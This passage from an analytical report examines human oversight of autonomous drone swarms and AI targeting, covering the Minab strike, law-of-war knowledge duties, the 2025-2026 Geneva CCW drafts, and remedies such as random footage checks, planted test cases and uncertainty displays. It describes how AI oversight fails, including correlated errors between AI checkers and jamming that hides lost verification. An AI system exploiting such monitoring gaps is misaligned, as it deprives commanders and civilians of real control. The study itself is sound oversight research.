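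The military had also cut back a separate check, the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. These teams had lost about 90% of their staff, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether the specialists would have raised questions about the school.

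The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Such imagery would date from around 2019, when other images already showed the walls and the pitch, so it is unclear what the officials were looking at. The Pentagon could resolve this by publishing its investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In late September the report was still unpublished, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

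The main published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. Claims about Maven's role therefore still rest mostly on anonymous accounts.

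Less than two weeks after the Minab strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The strike suggests that a human can make the final decision without learning the most important fact. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the same point to members of Congress in September: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

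The Minab case applies only partly to swarms. Central Command staff had more than 35 seconds and could have looked up a recent satellite image, so they had a better chance to check the target than a swarm's commander would. But Minab was a fixed site that planners knew from an old record, and a drone with a working camera might have shown them a playground. A swarm is less likely to attack a place because of outdated records, though it is more likely to misidentify what is currently there.

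### People who overruled the machine

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the report because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and imperfect, and Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

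American officers had faced a similar false alarm on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The officers contacted the radar stations and checked the satellite data directly, and found no missiles.

David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides about 20 miles from the Vincennes, was also tracking Flight 655 and correctly concluded that it was not a threat. His own radar showed the aircraft climbing, and his ship was not in a gunfight.

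All of them could compare the alarming report with another source. Petrov also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and knew enough about the satellites to doubt them. The officers at the warning systems had minutes to think, and no missile would launch simply because they took too long. The commander of the 100 drones has 35 seconds and sees a line of text that looks like any other, and the strike goes ahead unless the commander stops it.

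These successes are a biased sample, since people remember officers who overruled a machine and turned out to be right. The crew of the Vincennes was just as sure when it disregarded correct data. Petrov said he had thought the odds were about even that the attack was real. His radar check was still useful, because it would probably have shown something if the attack had been real.

An American intelligence analyst also caught the mistake at Minab. Bloomberg reported that the analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them. But the remarks went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the site kept its old classification until the missiles hit it.

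## What the law asks a commander to know

The analyst's remarks about the Minab school seem never to have reached the people who chose the targets. Under the law of armed conflict, not knowing that a target is civilian can be an excuse, but only for those who made enough effort to find out. The standard for enough effort comes from a 1977 treaty and a few cases about officers who trusted bad reports. States have spent years in Geneva trying to agree on a more specific standard for autonomous weapons.

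### Verifying a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low, and call off an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. Most lawyers think customary international law binds every state to take feasible precautions anyway, and the American military accepts a version of the duty.

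When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore does not require certainty, and it varies with the situation. A commander looking at a parked lorry can usually wait, but a ship's crew with eight seconds to stop a missile can verify very little.

One could argue that the swarm's summary satisfies Article 57 because most of the verification happened before launch. Testers had measured the classifier's accuracy, and the commander knew that about nine in ten nominations would be right. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague reasoned similarly that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. During the mission, the commander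 had 40 seconds per nomination and could do little more than read the line.

But the armed force chose to allow only 40 seconds per nomination. Three people could have checked all 60 nominations at two minutes each, or the swarm could have held its fire on stationary vehicles until someone had checked again. If "feasible" means only what is possible once an army has chosen a fast weapon and a single supervisor, the army can reduce its legal duty by buying faster weapons. The supervisor also can't verify a target by reading the line on the screen, since it repeats the label that caused the nomination. It is doubtful that 54 out of 60 is the "very high percentage" the committee had in mind.

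The case against relying on the summary looks stronger for the lorry, because a parked vehicle did not have to be struck within 35 seconds. It would be weaker if the software had reported a missile launcher preparing to fire.

The protocol also has a rule for doubt, but it helps the lorry less than one might expect. Under Article 52, attackers who are unsure whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is in military use must presume that it is not. That rule covers doubt about how a civilian object is being used, but here the uncertainty was about what the object was. The Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in 2023, has a broader rule that commanders should presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The commander saw "Truck, high confidence", which does indicate otherwise. The fuller output,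 which the commander never saw, was "Military truck 0.71, civilian lorry 0.24, drones disagree", and that might not have been enough for a careful officer.

The duty to call off an attack depends even more on what the screen shows. If the display omits the conflicting label, nothing "becomes apparent" to the commander and the duty never arises. A designer who removes signs of doubt to lighten the commander's workload therefore also reduces the commander's legal duties.

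### The reasonable commander

Courts judge commanders by the facts as they appeared at the time, not by what later turned out to be true. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to Finnmark in northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army, which they did not do in the way he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948, though it convicted him of others. It held that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given the situation as it appeared to him.

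A commander's honesty is no longer enough to satisfy the law. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". Britain's declaration on the protocol refers to information "from all sources" reasonably available at the time. So a commander who reads the summary sensibly may still fail the test if a better source was reasonably available.

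A German case from Afghanistan shows how heavily a commander can rely on one source. On 4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The aircraft's infrared video showed people around the tankers but not who they were. An Afghan informant, whom Klein's staff telephoned at least seven times, said that they were all insurgents. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010, accepting that Klein had believed no civilians were there. In 2016, the Federal Court of Justice found that he had not breached his duties. His critics point out that he declined the pilots' offer to fly low over the tankers first, which might have made the crowd scatter.

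On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had used an unsuitable method to locate it. Reviewers then checked the target against military and intelligence databases, but none had the embassy's correct location. The committee that examined the NATO campaign recommended no charges. It thought neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be blamed, because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and officials of another agency had misinformed the leaders.

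Both cases favour the commander of the 100 drones, who also relied on a source with a decent record and had no particular reason to suspect it. But seven calls to one informant still amount to one source, and several databases with the same gap are little better than one. If a court asks only whether a commander consulted the available information, it will excuse the kind of mistake a swarm makes when every report depends on one classifier.

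The test is also awkward because it depends on what the commander has been told. An officer who was taught about tarpaulins and sees rain would probably have to stop and think. Another officer with the same screen but worse training could more easily claim to have acted reasonably. An armed force could therefore protect its commanders in court by teaching them less. The committee on NATO's campaign partly addresses this problem, because it also wrote that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and make forces use available technical means to identify targets. On that view, a court would look beyond the 35 seconds to the people who chose the screen, the training and the number of staff. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike took this wider view when it faulted the United States for failing to verify the target.

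### What a superior should have known

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Its most disputed case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the general of Japanese troops who massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. Yamashita argued that he had not known about the massacres, partly because American attacks had wrecked his communications. An American military commission convicted him, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946. Critics have objected ever since that the commission punished him for crimes he had no means of knowing about.

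Later law is more precise about knowledge, though courts still differ. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers superiors who knew of a subordinate's breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening. Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2001, under a similar rule, that a superior is not liable merely for neglecting to seek information. The International Criminal Court's statute uses the phrase "should have known", and in a 2009 case the court's judges took this to include a duty to inquire. The defendant, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, had sent troops into a neighbouring country. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they found that the trial judges had allowed too little for how hard it is to command from a distance.

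None of this applies directly to a swarm, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. The doctrine could still apply if a staff officer set a reckless threshold or an operator ignored what was obviously a bus. Some lawyers want to extend it to machines by analogy.

Suppose a court did so, and the commander had sent out the same swarm every day for a month. The swarm would have attacked 180 civilian vehicles, and every evening the commander would have read "60 nominated, 60 destroyed". Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, the defence could argue that these reports gave the commander no reason to suspect a problem. A duty to inquire would have required the commander to check with a source other than the swarm, such as a patrol or the district's hospital.

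The defence has a weakness even under the more lenient standard, because the commander had seen the test results, and a 10% error rate means about 180 wrong targets in 1,800. A commander who cites the test record to show that the strikes were properly verified can hardly claim not to have expected the errors.

### The responsibility gap

The lorry driver's death may still not be a crime. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if the attacker acts with intent or knowledge, or, before some courts, recklessness, and the commander thought the lorry was a military truck. The commander did know almost for certain that the mission would hit something civilian, because with 60 nominations and an error rate of 10%, the chance of at least one mistake is 99.8% if the errors are independent. But the commander did not want this or know which strike it would be. Generals know the same about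 any long artillery campaign, and prosecutors do not treat that knowledge as an intention to attack civilians.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 as a "responsibility gap". Machines that learn can behave in ways their makers and users could neither foresee nor prevent, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. The programmer may have warned that the system sometimes picks the wrong target, the commander did not choose that target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody has to be able to answer for deaths in war.

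The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing to rely on the system. On this view, the commander chose to send the swarm over farmland and to have one person review 60 nominations. Anyone who releases a weapon with a known error rate takes on the risk, just as someone who fires inaccurate rockets does. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in 2015 and suggested that a senior person could formally accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

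This works well when the commander had a choice and knew enough to make it. A captain whose brigade has replaced its scouts with drones may have had neither the choice nor the knowledge. The people who bought the swarm, wrote the doctrine and set the staffing were then the ones who chose to rely on it, and criminal courts find it hard to convict people for procurement decisions. Formally accepting responsibility doesn't help much, because the commander learns nothing about lorries by signing. Such acceptance may just create the kind of scapegoat Elish described.

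Sparrow's argument depends largely on whether someone must be to blame for every death in war. Reasonable people have killed civilians by mistake in every war, and some of these deaths legally count as accidents. If the commander took every feasible precaution, the lorry case may be an accident too. The argument is stronger when the mistakes are regular and predictable and the armed force has organized its work so that no one person knows enough to be guilty. States can also pay compensation without anyone being guilty. The United States compensated the families of the Flight 655 victims without accepting legal liability.

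### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States have tried to settle some of these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). These elements could be used in a future agreement, whether binding or not.

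*Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Several of its provisions concerned what people know. Under the draft, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", take measures against automation bias, and ensure that a system's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". They should also ensure that the system cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning during the mission.

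The draft is less clear about who had to understand them. After the word "understood", it lists testing and training as the ways to achieve this, and it mentions commanders and operators only as people to train. Like the American directive, the draft dealt with how a system generally behaves. A commander who knew that the classifier confuses covered lorries with army trucks would have met the draft's standard, even without knowing that the classifier had just made that mistake.

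The clause on mission parameters also had a gap. It would have covered a swarm that extended its search beyond the district, but not an orchestrator that took "enemy vehicles" to include tractors, because interpreting an order that way leaves the parameters on file unchanged. Stop Killer Robots had a more basic complaint about the section on testing, training and bias, which recommended measures "in addition to" states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the group asked the experts to delete that phrase and argued for turning the text into a binding instrument.

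### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

By July 2026 the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). These requirements would have mattered more to the commander of a swarm than almost anything else in the text. An explainable system would give the commander some reason for identifying an object as a truck.

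The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that states disagreed about predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in the experts' last week. Peru wanted to keep all four, and Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability. Ukraine, which is at war and uses such technology, said that the clause on predictability and reliability reflected "ordinary common sense". Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", because no system is perfectly predictable. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms without a distinct legal meaning. It asked that a system's outputs be explainable to those who make decisions about developing and using it, which would include the commander. It took traceability to mean being able to reconstruct the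 data and logic behind an output, and thought that explainability covered this.

Explainability and traceability are not quite the same in practice, because a system might give the commander a plausible explanation and keep no record of it. Traceability in the British sense would have let an investigator find the conflicting label after the lorry was destroyed, and the next commander might have learned from it.

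On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he kept the disputed terms and tried to clarify them, but changed the clause on understanding. He explained that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so states should instead ensure that the matter "can be understood". He also used "material" throughout, because terms like "substantially" were too vague.

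The change in the verb matters if, for example, page 212 of the swarm's manual explains that tarpaulins confuse the classifier, but the commander has never opened the manual. The limitation can be understood, but nobody on duty understands it. The December wording would have required the state to address that. The chair had a point, since no government can guarantee what an officer understands. But a government can test officers, as air forces test pilots in simulators before letting them fly, and the text could easily have included a duty to do so.

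### What the final report kept

The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after the chair had stopped the clock. The UN's disarmament office lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Human Rights Watch considers the report "significantly watered down" and blames Russia and the United States, among others. By its account, the final version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. It also narrowed the law covered from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law.

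The weaker wording on understanding remained. The chair presented the report a week later and described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. He also listed a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures to put it into practice.

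*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that states should run such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suitably limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop them as far as feasible. The elements still call for measures against automation bias and bias in data and AI models, and rule out transferring responsibility to machines. None of these accounts mentions whether the provision on understandable interfaces was kept.

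If Human Rights Watch is right, the text calls on states to guard against commanders trusting a machine too much, but no longer calls for the machine to be explainable. A warning about automation bias does little to help a commander who has only the machine's summary to go by.

The example mission falls within the text. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on the last day what the experts meant by a "specific group of targets". People choose such a group themselves, and it can take a weapon outside the definition. He gave the example of a particular formation that personnel have identified. If they name only a class of targets, as in an order to destroy "enemy vehicles", and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon remains autonomous. He did not address a formation that scatters while the drones are on their way.

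### How states read it

Türkiye made the most detailed statement before the adoption. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already has, which for Türkiye do not include those of Additional Protocol I. It also said that autonomous functions may operate within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

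If Türkiye is right, the Geneva text does not add to what the commander of the 100 drones has a duty to know, which still depends on Article 57 and the reasonable commander standard. No other state has to accept this reading. But the experts worked by consensus, so anyone who later claims that all states agreed to more than existing law will have to account for Türkiye's statement.

Russia's position at the preparatory meeting was similar in effect. Its delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. France had reminded everyone on 3 September that the text was not a treaty, which was partly why France could accept it.

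In its working paper, the Red Cross accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions that go beyond existing law. Both came from its own position paper: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The December draft had contained a similar restriction, which the chair later removed. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but could be full of civilians again when the weapon strikes.

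Restricting targets in this way reduces what a commander has to know, because a warship does not quickly become civilian. The restriction would not have protected the lorry, because the software had labelled it as an army truck, which is arguably military by nature. The proposal deals with objects whose status changes, but does not address software that misidentifies an object.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

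The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next, and any one of them could block a decision. In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on them to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the talks ended at nearly 4:45 on Saturday morning. The parties never adopted an agenda and could not formally review how the convention is working. They did endorse the experts' elements and gave the group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. 日本時事新聞, citing the final document as adopted, compares the decision with the proposals on the table:

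| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

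Under the decision, the experts are to work out by consensus an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. This goes further than the old mandate, which was limited to elements of an instrument.

The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

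The parties left the instrument's legal force undecided. In their 2028 report, the experts are to recommend what form it should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty can block it, just as it could in November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and renewed its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Before the conference, it had complained that the experts' final text left out such a ban despite wide support.

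The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. They could bring back explainability or the stronger wording on understanding, but the published account of their mandate doesn't require them to. Campaigners have also pointed to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations without everyone's consent, as A News notes. A treaty negotiated there could be stricter about what commanders must know, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel have just voted against a much less demanding proposal.

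## Whether understanding can be restored, and at what cost

Armed forces can make a swarm easier to understand without waiting for the Geneva talks. Some remedies give the commander new information during the attack, such as a second source, raw footage or a display that shows how uncertain the system is. Others, such as a smaller district or instructions fixed in advance, reduce how much the commander has to know without adding information about any one vehicle. Training and rehearsal before the attack can help with both. Much of the evidence comes from airport security and laboratory tasks, and little comes from armed swarms.

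### An independent channel

A patrol, a satellite or a reconnaissance aircraft with its own crew could check the swarm's nominations without relying on its classifier. A good check could cut the chance that an unflagged nomination is wrong from 10% to about 2%, as calculated earlier.

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue that when the military uses machine learning models, a human who can verify the results independently has to do so. This is because a model produces an answer for every input, including objects unlike anything in its training data, and cannot reliably detect when that answer is wrong.

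Restoring understanding would mostly require more aircraft, more staff and more waiting. If a separate drone needs one minute to reach and film each object, it would take an hour to film all 60 nominations. A 40-minute mission would therefore need two drones, with someone watching each feed, and every strike would have to wait for its check.

A second AI could check the first more cheaply, but it may share the first one's faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike in models that were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more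 similar mistakes. If the same is true of drones' vision models, a second model could become less useful as a check as both improve.

Making the checker deliberately different from the system it checks helps somewhat. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With two contrasting languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. A radar probably differs more from a camera than one formal language does from another, but nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for a swarm.

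A second AI can also reinforce a commander's mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help and generally used it well. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time. But when a team was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, the team passed up 64.5% of its chances to adopt correct advice. A commander who expects enemy trucks might similarly trust the model that identifies a truck and dismiss the one that doesn't.

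### Random checks of raw footage

A reviewer could instead pick nominations at random and check the drones' footage. This can expose errors introduced after the camera recorded the scene, including wrong labels, omitted uncertainty and misleading wording. Mitchell and colleagues write that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, which is a reason to check the footage as well as the summary.

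In the example mission, six of the 60 nominations are wrong. If the reviewer checks *n* of them, the chance of missing all six errors is:

ways to choose *n* from the 54 correct nominations / ways to choose *n* from all 60

The chance of finding no errors is 5.5% with 22 checks and 4.6% with 23, so the reviewer needs 23 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 45 seconds each, these take about 17 of the mission's 40 minutes. Checking all 60 would take 45 minutes, longer than the mission.

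The number of checks depends heavily on how many errors there are and whether the reviewer recognises them:

| Wrong nominations | Errors the reviewer recognises on sight | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | All | 23 | 17 minutes |
| 3 of 60 | All | 38 | 29 minutes |
| 6 of 60 | Half | 47 | 35 minutes |
| 60 of 114 | All | 4 | 3 minutes |

The last row shows the wet day when the classifier mistakes 60 covered farm vehicles for military trucks. Random checks are best at finding this kind of failure, which would also kill the most civilians.

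The 23 checks are much worse at protecting a particular lorry, because on average they would find 2.3 of the six errors and miss the other 3.7. If a check finds an error, the commander should therefore pause the swarm or stop it attacking similar vehicles, since vetoing only the errors found would leave most of them in place. Each check also takes 45 seconds, but the lorry's countdown lasts only 35, so the swarm would have to hold its fire on any target under review.

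The calculation depends on the raw footage revealing the error, but a few seconds of video may not show the telling detail, such as the lorry's driver unloading animal feed. Reviewers may also do better if they see the footage before the machine's label. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with or without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion did worse than those who had not. Given only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 76%.

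Jamming may leave a link too weak for video but strong enough for the system's summary labels, so the screen can look normal after checking has become impossible. If the enemy jams only the northern half of the district, finding no errors in a sample from the south is no evidence about the north. The swarm could continue the attack with nobody checking it, or hold its fire whenever the footage stops, which would let the enemy end the attack with a jammer.

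The drones could also store the footage to be checked later, which would be too late for the lorry but useful for the next mission. At 23 checks per mission, 30 missions would give 690 checks, enough to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within roughly two percentage points. The army needs an error rate from real operations if it relies on limits set before launch.

Sampling uses little bandwidth because one reviewer watches one feed at a time instead of a hundred. It mainly requires the reviewer's time. Two people could look at all 60 nominations if they arrived at even intervals, so random checks matter most when there are more nominations or few staff.

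*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. For 60 cases, that is about 24 checks against 18. An army therefore cannot use a swarm's accuracy alone to work out how many reviewers it needs.

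Reviewers also get tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners detected fewer prohibited items after ten minutes of heavy work. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline grew steeper during the shift. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A 17-minute sample would fit within that limit, but one person checking all 60 nominations would exceed it.

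Reviewers may also abandon the sample and try to check everything. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants assigned to oversee an AI that graded tests started grading every test themselves, which used up much of the time the AI had saved.

### Planted test cases

Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was a test, and at many European airports those who miss too many must retrain. An army could similarly add known civilian lorries to the list of nominated targets and record whether the commander vetoes them. This would show whether the commander is still paying attention, but would not improve the commander's knowledge of the swarm.

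*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses this kind of testing for civilian AI under EU law. A regulator could use a checklist to check whether the overseer is trained and has a stop button. It could also have overseers monitor the system for a while and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. The commander in the example would pass the checklist but might well fail the second test.

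Planted cases can improve attention as well as measure it, though only for what people have practised finding. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of similar shapes for rare targets. In an experiment with 32 students, adding planted cases with feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another experiment, with two kinds of target, students got no better at finding a kind that never appeared among the planted cases. A commander tested with planted farm lorries might therefore get no better at noticing a bus.

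Fake threats also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport, where screeners caught 88% of planted threats on average. The raters judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners can recognise a test by its flaws, a high score may be a poor measure of how well they would find a real bomb.

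A false target nomination planted to test a swarm's commander would need footage that matched the day's weather and terrain. A commander who saw only a line of text could not catch the fake, however attentive, so the test would not measure attention.

Three planted cases would use two of the mission's 40 minutes. A commander who catches 88% of them would still miss one or more in about a third of missions, so the army would need results from many missions to identify a poor supervisor. The software would also have to reliably prevent drones from attacking whatever stands at the invented position.

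### Displays of uncertainty and disagreement

Engineers could put the lorry's scores and the one drone's conflicting label back on the screen. This would take very little bandwidth and restore information that compression removes. Whether people would use that information well is less certain.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the advice based on each source. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the two sources agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

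The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants therefore lost nothing by ignoring disagreement, but they were mistaken if they took agreement as proof that the AI was right. Disagreement could be more informative in a swarm. In an earlier example, 42% of targets with a conflicting label were wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. The study doesn't show whether people would learn to use such a strong signal.

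Mishra and colleagues recommend a display that shows the separate assessments only when they conflict, and states what the conflict means for the system's reliability. For the lorry, the screen might read "Drones disagree: about four in ten such targets are wrong". It would omit messages such as "two drones agree", which sound reassuring even when both drones run the same model.

Written explanations have a similar weakness, because they can raise trust without helping people find errors. In the used-car study, explanations improved people's decisions, but mainly by getting them to follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is right three times in four. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found explanations gave no benefit over showing the AI's prediction alone. In *AI Knows Best?*, wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a label alone, with written reasons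 or with highlighted passages.

The best reply is that some explanations can be checked. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation. In another study they cite, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in particular. A picture with a box around a supposed gun barrel gives the commander something to inspect, whereas the sentence "profile consistent with a military truck" does not.

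Confidence scores need to be accurate as well as visible. Stadelmann and colleagues describe methods for this, such as running several models and comparing their answers. These methods take more computing power and expertise, and the models can still give wrong answers high confidence scores. On a small drone, running five models instead of one would use battery power the drone needs for flying.

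### Training against systems that fail

The Army revised its crew training after the Patriot shootdowns, and experiments suggest that such training works better if trainees see the system fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. All the students heard that the aid might fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training.

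When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 80% of those who had only heard the warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures. The second time, the two groups did about equally well, so the first group seems to have learned the same thing from one real failure, though in a war that failure could kill people.

The training did not carry over to another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the reverse, that practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch for missed alarms.

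The lorry is a case of wrong diagnosis, since the software confidently reported it as a truck. A swarm's commander would need practice with both such errors and dangers that the software never mentions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The 2008 experiment is too small to overturn that conclusion, but it suggests that training can at least reduce particular errors.

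Stadelmann and colleagues propose training centres where teams practise with their AI equipment and instructors record where both the people and the software go wrong. They also suggest adjusting the AI to each team, which they call speculative. Adjusting a weapon this way could have a serious drawback, because each change could make earlier tests and the commander's own experience less reliable guides to how the system behaves.

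### Rehearsal

Rehearsal aims to let a commander predict how a swarm will behave if, for example, rain starts or half the district closes. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes adjusting the simulation's speed to suit people, slowing down systems that act too fast to follow and speeding up those that do almost nothing for weeks. For swarms, she suggests quickly running many simulations with different risks and showing people the range of results.

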